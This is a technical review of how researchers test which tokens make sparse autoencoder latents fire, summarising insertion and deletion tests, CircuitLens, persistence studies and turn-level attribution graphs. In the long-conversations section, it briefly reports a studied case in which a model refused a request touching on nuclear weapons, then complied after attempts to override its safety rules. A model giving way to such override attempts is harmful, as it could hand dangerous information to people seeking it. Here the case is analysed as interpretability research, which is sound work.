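The invented latent fires only when $p$ exceeds 3. Removing one word lowers $p$ from 5 to 3 under the additive rule and from 5 to 1 under the joint rule, so the activation drops from 5 to zero in both cases. The truncation test also gives the same activations under both rules: 0, 0, 5. Someone who measured only the activation would conclude that the latent needs both words, but would miss that each word supplies half of the evidence under the additive rule. They could still identify the redundant rule, which gives activations of 0, 5, 5.

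Sudden changes like this are common in top-k autoencoders. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off one latent at a time in small Pythia models and measured the response of latents in the next layer. In five public pairs of autoencoders, this changed which latents were active in 74% to 89% of cases. When a latent switched on or off, its activation typically changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its pre-activation. Latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the top-k pairs, but only 5% in a ReLU pair, where activations rise smoothly from zero.

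The same cut-off applies when a word changes, although Li's experiments changed latents. The solution is to estimate the change in every pre-activation and then reapply the top-k rule. On one pair of Pythia-70M autoencoders, this lowered the median error in the predicted activations from 74% of the true change to 12%. The cut-off has to be recalculated from the new pre-activations. In a comparison that also included weaker interventions, the error was 52% with the old cut-off and 3% with a recalculated one.

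The same approach works for gradient estimates of a word's effect. Under the additive rule, the gradient correctly predicts that removing "dog" will lower $p$ to 3, and applying the threshold to that correctly predicts that the latent will stop firing.

### Insertion and deletion tests

A list of credited words makes a prediction: restoring the highest-ranked words should bring the latent back quickly, and replacing them should switch it off quickly. The tests work as follows:

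1. Rank the earlier tokens by attribution score, from the most positive to the most negative.
2. For a deletion test, start with the original text and replace tokens in that order, measuring the latent at the target position after each step.
3. For an insertion test, replace every earlier token but keep the current token, then restore tokens in the same order.
4. Plot both curves and calculate the area under each. A good ranking gives a large area for insertion and a small one for deletion.

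*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, saves time by dividing the tokens into at most 20 groups of similar size. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each group would have 50, and a latent's activation might return once the first group is restored, which wouldn't show which of those 50 tokens mattered. It is better to restore the first ten or so tokens individually and then use larger groups.

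The same paper ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores. For a latent, this would restore strongly suppressive tokens early, which could keep the latent off even after the tokens that support it have returned. Ranking by signed score restores the suppressive tokens last. The insertion curve may then rise above the original value before it falls, which doesn't indicate an error. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) shows a similar rise when a method that scores pairs of tokens leaves out redundant information.

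Even a perfect ranking gives different insertion and deletion curves depending on the latent's rule. Suppose there are ten earlier tokens, including "vet" and "dog", and a method correctly ranks these two highest. Under the redundant rule, where either token is enough, the latent recovers fully after one insertion, but it takes two deletions to remove the context's whole effect. Under the joint rule, where both tokens are needed, it takes two insertions and one deletion. A random ranking would need an average of 3.7 insertions to recover the latent under the redundant rule and 7.3 under the joint rule. The tests can therefore be used to compare two rankings for the same firing, but a better curve for one latent than for another doesn't mean that its ranking is more accurate.

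The choice of replacement matters as much here as when removing a single word, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only when they use the same replacement. Repeating the test from unrelated prose instead of padding shows whether the result depends on the replacement.

Some tests don't rank tokens but keep each one at random, with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. The paper's correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 keep 60% of the tokens on average, while their squares, 0.81 and 0.09, keep 45%. With this correction,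 no method was consistently best at finding a sufficient set of tokens.

Huang and Chan run their tests both with attention recalculated after each change and with attention fixed at its original values. A test with fixed attention is a poor check on a score that was also computed with fixed attention. If "vet" only makes a head attend to "dog", both direct feature attribution and a deletion test with fixed attention would show no effect from "vet". With attention recalculated, removing "vet" lowers $p$ from 5 to 1.

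### Comparing with random tokens

In one benchmark that *Matryoshka Attribution* uses, a random ranking of a model's components scores about 0.25 rather than zero, because the last part of the curve includes enough of them to restore the original behaviour. Attribution methods need to beat this kind of baseline, and some do so only narrowly.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on predictions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each method's score is the probability of the correct answer when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, minus the probability when those tokens are removed. The table gives the scores in percentage points, averaged over different numbers of tokens.

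| Ranking | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient-times-activation | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient-times-activation was no better than chance on two of the three datasets, but clearly better on reading comprehension. For film reviews, the probability stayed at about 84% even when tokens were removed in random order. This may be because reviews often repeat their verdict in different words, or because the model can easily guess the answer. All these tests replaced tokens with zero vectors and measured the model's predictions, so the methods could rank differently for latents.

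To check a single firing, a researcher can compare the credited tokens with random earlier tokens from the same text. Suppose replacing "vet" and "dog" together lowers the pre-activation by 4. The researcher then replaces 99 random pairs of other earlier tokens in the same way. If no random pair has as large an effect, the credited pair ranks first out of 100, which would happen by chance 1% of the time.

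The random words should resemble the credited ones in distance from the target and part of speech. Nouns usually matter more than articles, and nearby words more than distant ones, so almost any nearby noun would have a larger effect than a random set of distant function words.

The same runs also give the pre-activations of other latents at the target position. If replacing "dog" weakens most of them to a similar degree, the edit probably disrupted the text in general. An effect mainly on the pets latent is much better evidence that "dog" helped make it fire.

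### Moving the credited words

If the credited words are sufficient, they should also make the latent fire in another text. To check a single firing, the researcher copies the current token and the credited words into unrelated prose, keeping their order and approximate spacing, then measures the latent's activation at the copied current token. Token injection, which Ma and colleagues used to test reasoning latents, applies the same idea to many latents at once.

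For the invented latent, copying "dog" and the current token gives a pre-activation of 3 under the additive rule, 5 under the redundant rule and 1 under the joint rule. Copying "vet" as well gives 5 under all three rules. As a control, the researcher should also copy the current token with random words from the original text instead of the credited words.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the new text may contain a word that suppresses the latent, or the credited words may work only as part of a longer phrase. It therefore helps to try several texts, and to move the whole phrase if the separate words fail. After a success, the researcher still needs to remove the credited words from the original text, because other words there may also have been enough to make the latent fire.

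### CaFE, an insertion test on images

The most direct comparison of attribution methods for sparse autoencoder latents comes from image models. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They trained an autoencoder for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches.

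As in text, a latent may fire on one image patch because of another. Han and colleagues' method, CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), traces the activation back to the input and scores each patch. One latent, which they labelled "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor in the background, and CaFE traced this to spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

The insertion test starts with a blank image, adds patches in order of score, and measures how quickly the latent's activation returns. Ranking patches by AttnLRP scores restored the activation fastest, ahead of gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. The usual ranking, by activation, did much worse across layers. Even latents that fired on the relevant part of the image recovered somewhat faster with attribution scores.

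Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer and counted those that fired in a different place from the patches that caused them to fire. Such latents were rare before layer 9, where all of them fired only at a special position that summarises the image. They were most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14% of the latents inspected.

This figure is a rough estimate. It represents about 14 latents out of 100, and even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. The sample was the first 100 latents, which may be unrepresentative because Matryoshka autoencoders, the type used here, normally place the most general latents first. Han and colleagues assigned the labels by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective, and the labels depend on the attribution scores being right.

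The study also doesn't establish how the credited patches combine. Han and colleagues say that the "Despair" latent fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. But a map could highlight both even if either were enough to make it fire, just as integrated gradients gave the invented latent the same scores under every rule. Covering the pills alone, the face alone, and then both would show whether the latent needs both.

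The result might not carry over to text, because a patch can attend to every other patch in the image, while a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A blank image is also a more natural starting point than a text made of padding. AttnLRP is a promising method to try on language models, but its success on images doesn't establish that it will be the most accurate method for text.

### The closest equivalents in text

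Han and colleagues suggest extending CaFE to language models. No published study appears to have repeated their full insertion comparison on a language model's latents, but some have covered parts of it.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far back the causes of a neuron's activation lie in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 128 random MLP neurons from each layer and found the 20 strongest examples for each neuron in 1,000 web documents, each truncated to 128 tokens. They used RelP to divide each activation among the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and nearby text explained progressively less in later layers.

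In later layers, most of the attribution went to the start token, which carries no information about the text. The researchers excluded it, so their results for those layers describe only the smaller share that went to other tokens. RelP also misses words that affect only where an attention head attends. The study is good evidence that distant text matters for many neurons, but neurons are not sparse autoencoder latents, and the researchers didn't check the scores with insertion tests.

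Golimblevskaia and colleagues come closer to an insertion test with CircuitLens, which reduces each text to the tokens credited with making a transcoder unit fire. They then give the reduced text to a language model to describe the unit. Running the original model on the reduced text and measuring the unit again would turn each example into a one-step insertion test.

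## Deciding whether a latent responds to the current token or to earlier text

The cause of a latent's firing can change from one position to the next, so a general claim about the latent requires testing many firings. It also requires a test that changes the current token while keeping the earlier text the same.

### Four versions of each text

For each firing, the researcher measures the pre-activation in the original text, with the current token moved into unrelated text, with a different token in the original context, and with both changed. Suppose the threshold is 4, the original value is 6, and the value with both changed is −1. The two middle measurements then show what the latent depends on:

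- If the token gives 5.5 in unrelated text and other tokens give −0.8 in the original context, the word is responsible.
- If the values are −0.7 and 5.2, the context is responsible.
- If both are close to −1, the latent needs this word in this context, like the latent for "the" in mathematical writing.
- If both are 2.5, the word and the context each add 3.5. The latent again fires only when both are present, but neither depends on the other.

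As in the tests on earlier tokens, the substitutes should include unrelated words as well as similar ones.

These results, together with the tests on earlier tokens, lead to a verdict.

| Verdict | Current token in unrelated texts | Other tokens in the same context | Changes to the earlier text | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | Latent fires | Latent stays off | Little effect | Many texts with the token where the latent stays off |
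| Current token, only in some contexts | Latent rarely fires | Latent stays off | Replacing the relevant context switches it off | Firing on the token in most unrelated texts, or on other tokens in the same context |
| Local span | Latent stays off | Latent fires on most tokens | Removing a nearby opening word or mark switches it off | Firing without the opening, or long after the span closes |
| Topic | Latent stays off, except on topic words | Latent fires on most tokens | Several related words support it, at varying distances | Texts on the topic where it stays off once one particular word is gone |
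| Repetition | Latent stays off | Latent fires only on tokens that also occurred earlier | Changing the earlier copy switches it off; changing both copies to the same new word does not | Firing on first occurrences |
| Mixed | Differs between groups of texts | Differs between groups of texts | Differs between groups of texts | A larger sample in which one pattern covers nearly every firing |
| Undecided | Depends on the filler text | Depends on the substitute | Depends on the baseline, or the methods disagree | The same result with several fillers and baselines |

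The repetition test needs care when the latent also depends on what followed the earlier copy. For the "board" latent, changing both copies of "chalk" to "mother" should leave it active because "board" still follows the first copy, but changing "board" should switch it off.

Some latents respond to a class of words. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, for example, describes latents whose activations follow a token's part of speech. A latent for nouns might fire on "happiness" without context but need context to fire on "record", which can also be a verb. Calling this latent mixed would hide that it responds to nouns in both cases. The paper's position latents fit none of the rows, so it helps to rule them out first, using the same-length filler from the truncation test.

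### How many firings to test

A reasonable sample is 100 firings from 100 different documents, with ten from each of ten equally wide activation ranges. Firings from the same document often share a cause, so they provide less evidence than firings from separate documents. About half the sampled firings should be the strongest in their run of consecutive firings, and the rest should come from elsewhere in the run. The sample also needs around 50 texts that contain the suspected cause but don't make the latent fire, because firings alone can't show that a cause sometimes fails.

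A small sample of firings can miss a secondary cause. If one firing in 20 has a different cause, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. With 60 firings, the chance falls below 5%. Even if 100 random firings all have the same cause, up to 3% of all firings could still have a different one.

Sampling equally from each activation range gives strong firings more weight than they have in ordinary text. Suppose there are ten ranges, and 90% of firings fall in the weakest. If the current token explains 20% of firings in that range and all firings in the other nine, the plain average over ranges is 92%, but the current token explains only $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 28\%$ of all firings. The researcher should report each range separately and weight any overall figure by the number of firings in each range.

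A single verdict is reasonable if at least 80% of the firings in every range fit it. If a second pattern covers more than about 10% of all firings, "mixed" is more accurate. These cut-offs are judgement calls, so the verdict should include the counts. With five fillers or substitutes for each altered version, the four-way test takes 1,600 runs for 100 firings, or 16 seconds at 100 runs a second.

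### CircuitLens

CircuitLens automates much of this work for transcoder units. Golimblevskaia and colleagues record a unit's highest activation in each text, sort these values into 20 bins, and draw 100 texts. An activation in a bin with $n_b$ members gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}} .$$

A bin with a thousand times as many activations as another therefore has only about twice the total weight. The paper calls these quantile bins, but quantile bins normally hold equal numbers of activations, in which case the weights would change nothing. A reimplementation should use equal-width bins to get the intended effect.

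CircuitLens then applies direct feature attribution and keeps the attention head and source token pairs whose contributions are outliers. It masks every token except the current one and the sources in those pairs. This step revealed what activates the layer 12 unit that had no evident theme.

The next step groups texts in which the unit fired for similar reasons. Each text gets a set of contributors, made up of earlier transcoder units and attention heads, with each head listed together with the distance to its source token. The method drops contributors that appear in too few texts, then compares every two sets by their Jaccard similarity:

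$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

If two texts have three contributors each and share two of them, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups texts that have enough close neighbours and leaves the rest as outliers. A language model describes each cluster from the masked texts, then merges the descriptions into one.

One latent in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the grouping helps. In one cluster, it fires on words such as "and", "our" and "the" in anatomical writing, and earlier latents for body parts and joints contribute. The contributors respond to dashes and hyphenated expressions in a second cluster, and to medical text and abbreviations in a third. This latent would probably count as mixed in the table of verdicts.

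The number of clusters averaged 1.05 per unit in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These averages are not a reliable count of separate causes. For example, a unit for colour words split into two clusters, white clothing and green or black containers, under one clustering setting, but formed a single cluster under a slightly looser one.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested the descriptions with a language model as judge. Clarity measures whether texts written from the description make the unit fire. Responsiveness measures whether the unit fires more strongly on ordinary texts that match the description, and purity measures whether it fires only on those texts. The table gives averages over the ten layers they tested. MaxAct* shows a language model 15 of a unit's 1,000 strongest examples, and Neuronpedia is a public website with automatic descriptions.

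| Method | Texts behind the descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, input patterns | Full range, 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens with output patterns and WeightLens tokens | Full range, 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, input patterns | Strongest, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | Strongest, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
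| Neuronpedia | Existing descriptions | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The fair comparison is between the two methods that used the same 2.3 billion tokens. CircuitLens improved clarity substantially, from 0.43 to 0.60, but responsiveness and purity only slightly. In layer 12, where context matters most, clarity was low for both methods, at 0.27 and 0.17. On the smaller dataset, CircuitLens with input patterns alone scored below MaxAct* on all three measures. The researchers argue that sampling the full range represents a unit more faithfully, but we can't tell from these scores whether they are right, because the full-range sample also came from about a hundredth of the data.

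The scores also evaluate descriptions, so they don't establish that the unmasked tokens made the unit fire. Several choices in the method make distant causes hard to find. The researchers split their data into single sentences, so the method can't identify a word in an earlier sentence as a cause. They also recorded only the highest activation in each text, which for a topic unit will often be on a topic word. Each attention contributor includes a distance, so if a unit reads "dog" from three tokens back in one text and 15 back in another, the two texts share no attention contributor for that word, and clusters will therefore favour fixed phrases.

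Storing the activations takes five hours, and the analysis then takes about eight GPU-hours for 1,000 units. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest extending it to sparse autoencoders with gradient-based attribution. To decide whether a latent responds to the current token or to earlier text, the researcher would also need longer texts, more than one position from each, and a replacement test on the tokens that remain after masking.

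### Why a latent stays active

A latent that fires on 50 tokens in a row may have one cause or many. In an article about dogs, every sentence may supply new evidence, such as "leash" or "puppy". The latent may instead depend on a single early "dog", which attention reads again at each position. Or the model may have stored the subject at a position in between, perhaps at the end of a sentence, and attention reads it from there at later positions.

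A latent does not keep itself active from one token to the next. Suppose the autoencoder reads the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Attention in layer 12 can read earlier positions only as they were before that layer, so the latent's value at one token can't affect its value at the next while the model processes a given text. Information passed only between adjacent tokens could travel at most 13 tokens, because there are 13 attention layers below the autoencoder (layers 0 to 12). Carrying information across a run of 50 tokens therefore takes at least one longer jump.

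*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* builds the missing memory into the autoencoder. Each latent has a state that combines its previous value with the new activation:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)} .$$

Training sets $\lambda_j$ separately for each latent. If $\lambda_j$ is 0.9 and the latent has an activation of 10 on one token and zero afterwards, the state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and falls below 0.5 after seven tokens. The activation from $k$ tokens ago contributes exactly $(1-\lambda_j)\lambda_j^k a_j^{(t-k)}$ to the current state. These contributions only show when the latent fired, so each earlier activation still needs its own explanation.

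Distinguishing between reading and storage in an ordinary autoencoder requires interventions. For example, "dog" might appear 20 tokens before the target position, with only words unrelated to animals in between.

| Intervention | If the target reads "dog" directly | If it reads a stored state |
|---|---|---|
| Block the target from attending to "dog" | Latent stops firing | Latent keeps firing |
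| Block the positions in between from attending to "dog" | Latent keeps firing | Latent stops firing |
| Replace "dog", but restore the original vectors at the positions in between | Latent stays off | Latent fires again |

The restored vectors must come from every layer below the autoencoder, because different heads may read vectors from different layers. Restoring one position at a time shows where the model stored the information. Full stops are a good place to start, since some earlier research found that the vector at a full stop holds a summary of the preceding sentence.

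If the latent still fires when either route is blocked alone, it may use both, and blocking them together should switch it off. To test for new evidence, the researcher keeps "dog" and replaces the words in between with unrelated ones. A clear drop in activation means those words were contributing, even if "dog" alone keeps the latent above its threshold.

Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar when they joined unrelated texts, such as a biology question, a letter from Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*. Most of the strongest latents changed at the boundaries, but some kept firing in later passages on other subjects, which probably contained no new evidence for them. The researchers suggest that the model may retain past context, but they did not test whether later positions use the first passage directly or a stored summary of it.

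### Persistence in five models

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how long latents stay active in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They defined a firing episode as an unbroken run of tokens on which a latent is active, and the episode's persistence as its length in tokens. For each layer, they took the 1,000 latents active on the most tokens and averaged each latent's persistence over its episodes. The texts came from two collections and were 150 to 225 tokens long.

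Persistence grew with depth in all five models, mostly over the first half of the network, and then levelled off or declined slightly. In the first layer, almost every latent fired for one token at a time. In deeper layers, some latents stayed active for tens of tokens on average, though fewer than 1% in any layer averaged more than 25. This fits Foote and colleagues' finding that neurons in later layers needed more context, but the two studies measured different things.

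The definition is sensitive to brief gaps. For a typical latent, 5% to 11% of episodes end because the latent is inactive for a single token before firing again. This could easily happen when a latent's activation is close to its threshold. Joining episodes across such gaps raised a layer's average persistence by 10% to 44%, but the trend with depth stayed the same.

Latents that fire often have longer runs by chance. If a latent is active on a share $f$ of tokens, independently at each one, its average run is $1/(1-f)$ tokens, or 1.05 when $f$ is 5%. To control for this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the recorded positions within each text, which keeps every latent's frequency but destroys the order. In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence rose from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens across the layers in the real order but stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 after shuffling, so frequency doesn't explain the growth.

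But shuffling doesn't show that the latents track earlier text. A base64 latent can fire on a long run of fragments that would each activate it alone, and shuffling those fragments among ordinary words would break up that run too. Conversely, the "board" latent may fire on a single token because of a word much earlier in the text. Measuring where a latent fires therefore can't show whether it responds to the current token or to earlier text. A better control would give the model each token of an episode by itself and count how many still activate the latent.

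Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that layers with more persistent latents had higher autocorrelation, which is the average dot product between a layer's vectors at two positions a given distance apart, after centring and scaling. A high value means the vectors are similar. At very long distances, much of the autocorrelation came from a component shared by the whole text, but the link with persistence remained after the researchers removed that component.

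They then removed one persistent latent's direction from the vectors at every position in an episode except the last, and measured how much their dot products with the last vector fell. They did this for 500 long episodes in a late layer of each model.

| Model | Fall after removing one latent | Fall after removing three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9% | 5.8–7.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2% | 4.6–6.2% |
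| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4% | 4.4–5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3% | 10.3–20.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2–13.3% | 18.0–24.3% |

The ranges cover the two text collections. Removing a control latent, which was active at the start of the episode but did not persist, changed the autocorrelation by at most 0.7%. But the control was not evenly matched. In the one case the paper reports in detail, the persistent latent accounted for 1.2% of a vector's squared length and the control for 0.29%.

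The vector at the last position never changes in this experiment, so it is not token attribution. If two vectors have components of 2 and 3 along a latent's direction, removing that component from the first vector lowers their dot product by 6, no matter how the components arose. The result shows that persistent latents make up part of what nearby vectors have in common. It doesn't show that the earlier position influenced the later one, or which token made the latent fire at either position. Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether autocorrelation predicts how a model responds to changes in earlier tokens.

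### Long conversations

Testing every earlier token is slow in a long conversation, and it may be more useful to find which message mattered. Der, Kamath and Thompson developed a method for this in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). They average the residual vectors over each turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an autoencoder on the averages. Each latent has a single activation per turn, and many represent properties of the whole message, such as its style or whether it contains an error.

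The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and autoencoders with 32,768 latents at four layers. They adapted attribution graphs so that each node is a latent in one turn. A ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes, compared with 128,000 for an autoencoder that reads single tokens. The connection from latent $A$ in one turn to latent $B$ in another has the weight

$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|} \sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat d_A \cdot g_t) .$$

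Here $T_A$ is the set of tokens in the source turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, $\hat d_A$ is the decoder direction of $A$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $B$'s average pre-activation with respect to the residual vector at token $t$. The formula applies gradient-times-activation to a whole turn.

To test the graphs, Der and colleagues wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Each question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the attribution to the output above its share with a neutral question. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise by chance once in 256 times. But the increases were only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. A multiplication problem raised the share of the paragraph on mathematics from 6.2% to 7.0%, while the paragraph giving the assistant's name had 20.2% even with the neutral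 question. The change from a neutral baseline is therefore more informative than the raw share. Autoencoders that read single tokens did about equally well on this test.

The method looked more useful in a 14-turn conversation where the model first refused a request, then complied, and finally began repeating itself. The researchers traced a latent for repetitive text back to one for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. Tracing with a single-token autoencoder led to latents for chemical names and JSON, a data format. This is only one conversation, which the researchers chose and traced by hand.

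They also tested the 40 strongest connections in each graph by intervention. They added a vector of length 1 along the source latent's direction at every token of its turn, then measured the target latent's pre-activation. They ran 36,000 interventions across 300 conversations and three types of autoencoder. The direction of the change matched the prediction in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The size matched less well, particularly in longer conversations and for turn-averaged latents.

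Part of that mismatch comes from the comparison. The weight scales with the source latent's activation and is divided by the length of its turn, but the added vector always has length 1 and is added at every token. Two connections with the same effect per unit would therefore give the same measured change, even if one source latent were five times as active and its weight five times as large. This makes the test better at confirming the direction of the gradients than at measuring their accuracy. The test also only adds a fixed vector to a turn, so finding out whether a latent depends on that turn still requires replacing the turn's text and measuring the latent again.

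Averaging hides which tokens in a turn mattered, but the encoder's weighted sum makes it possible to recover some of this. For a turn $T$,

$$w_i \cdot \bar x + b_i = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} (w_i \cdot x_t + b_i) ,$$

so the turn's pre-activation is exactly the average of one value per token. Tokens with high values are where the evidence sits, though attention may have brought it there from somewhere else. The full autoencoder should not run on single tokens, because its reconstruction error there is 1.8 times the vectors' squared length, worse than an output of zero. A practical approach is to use the turn-level graph to choose a message, then test sentences and words within it.

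### How training affects the verdict

Training partly determines whether a dictionary contains mostly word latents or topic latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with a reward that pushed 20% of the latents to stay similar from token to token and to differ between texts. In Gemma, the largest jumps in these latents' activations, relative to changes in the model's own vectors, averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder trained without this reward. Both autoencoders reconstructed 75% of the variance.

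Changing what training rewarded changed the latents again. When the researchers working with Pythia compared each token with a random recent one instead of its immediate neighbour, a simple classifier using five latents became 11 percentage points better at telling which passage a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. The language model was the same in both cases, so the share of context-dependent latents in a dictionary depends on how the dictionary was trained as well as on the model. The same caution applies to the 45% to 90% of supposed reasoning latents that responded to inserted tokens in the study by Ma and colleagues, and to the roughly 14% of latents that fired away from their causes in one layer of an image model.

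*Beyond Token Scale* found a similar effect with autoencoders that take as input the average vector of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of the chunk autoencoders' latents represented a stable high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on single tokens of the same text.

The paper's test for separating a meaning from its usual words would also work on an ordinary latent. The researchers chose one latent from each autoencoder's dictionary for passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another. They rewrote the passages to remove words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan, and wrote others that kept the words but had no change of plan. The chunk-level latent detected 66% of the passages without the usual words, while the latents from two single-token autoencoders detected less than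 5%. Because these results cover only one latent per dictionary, other latents in the single-token dictionaries might have done better.
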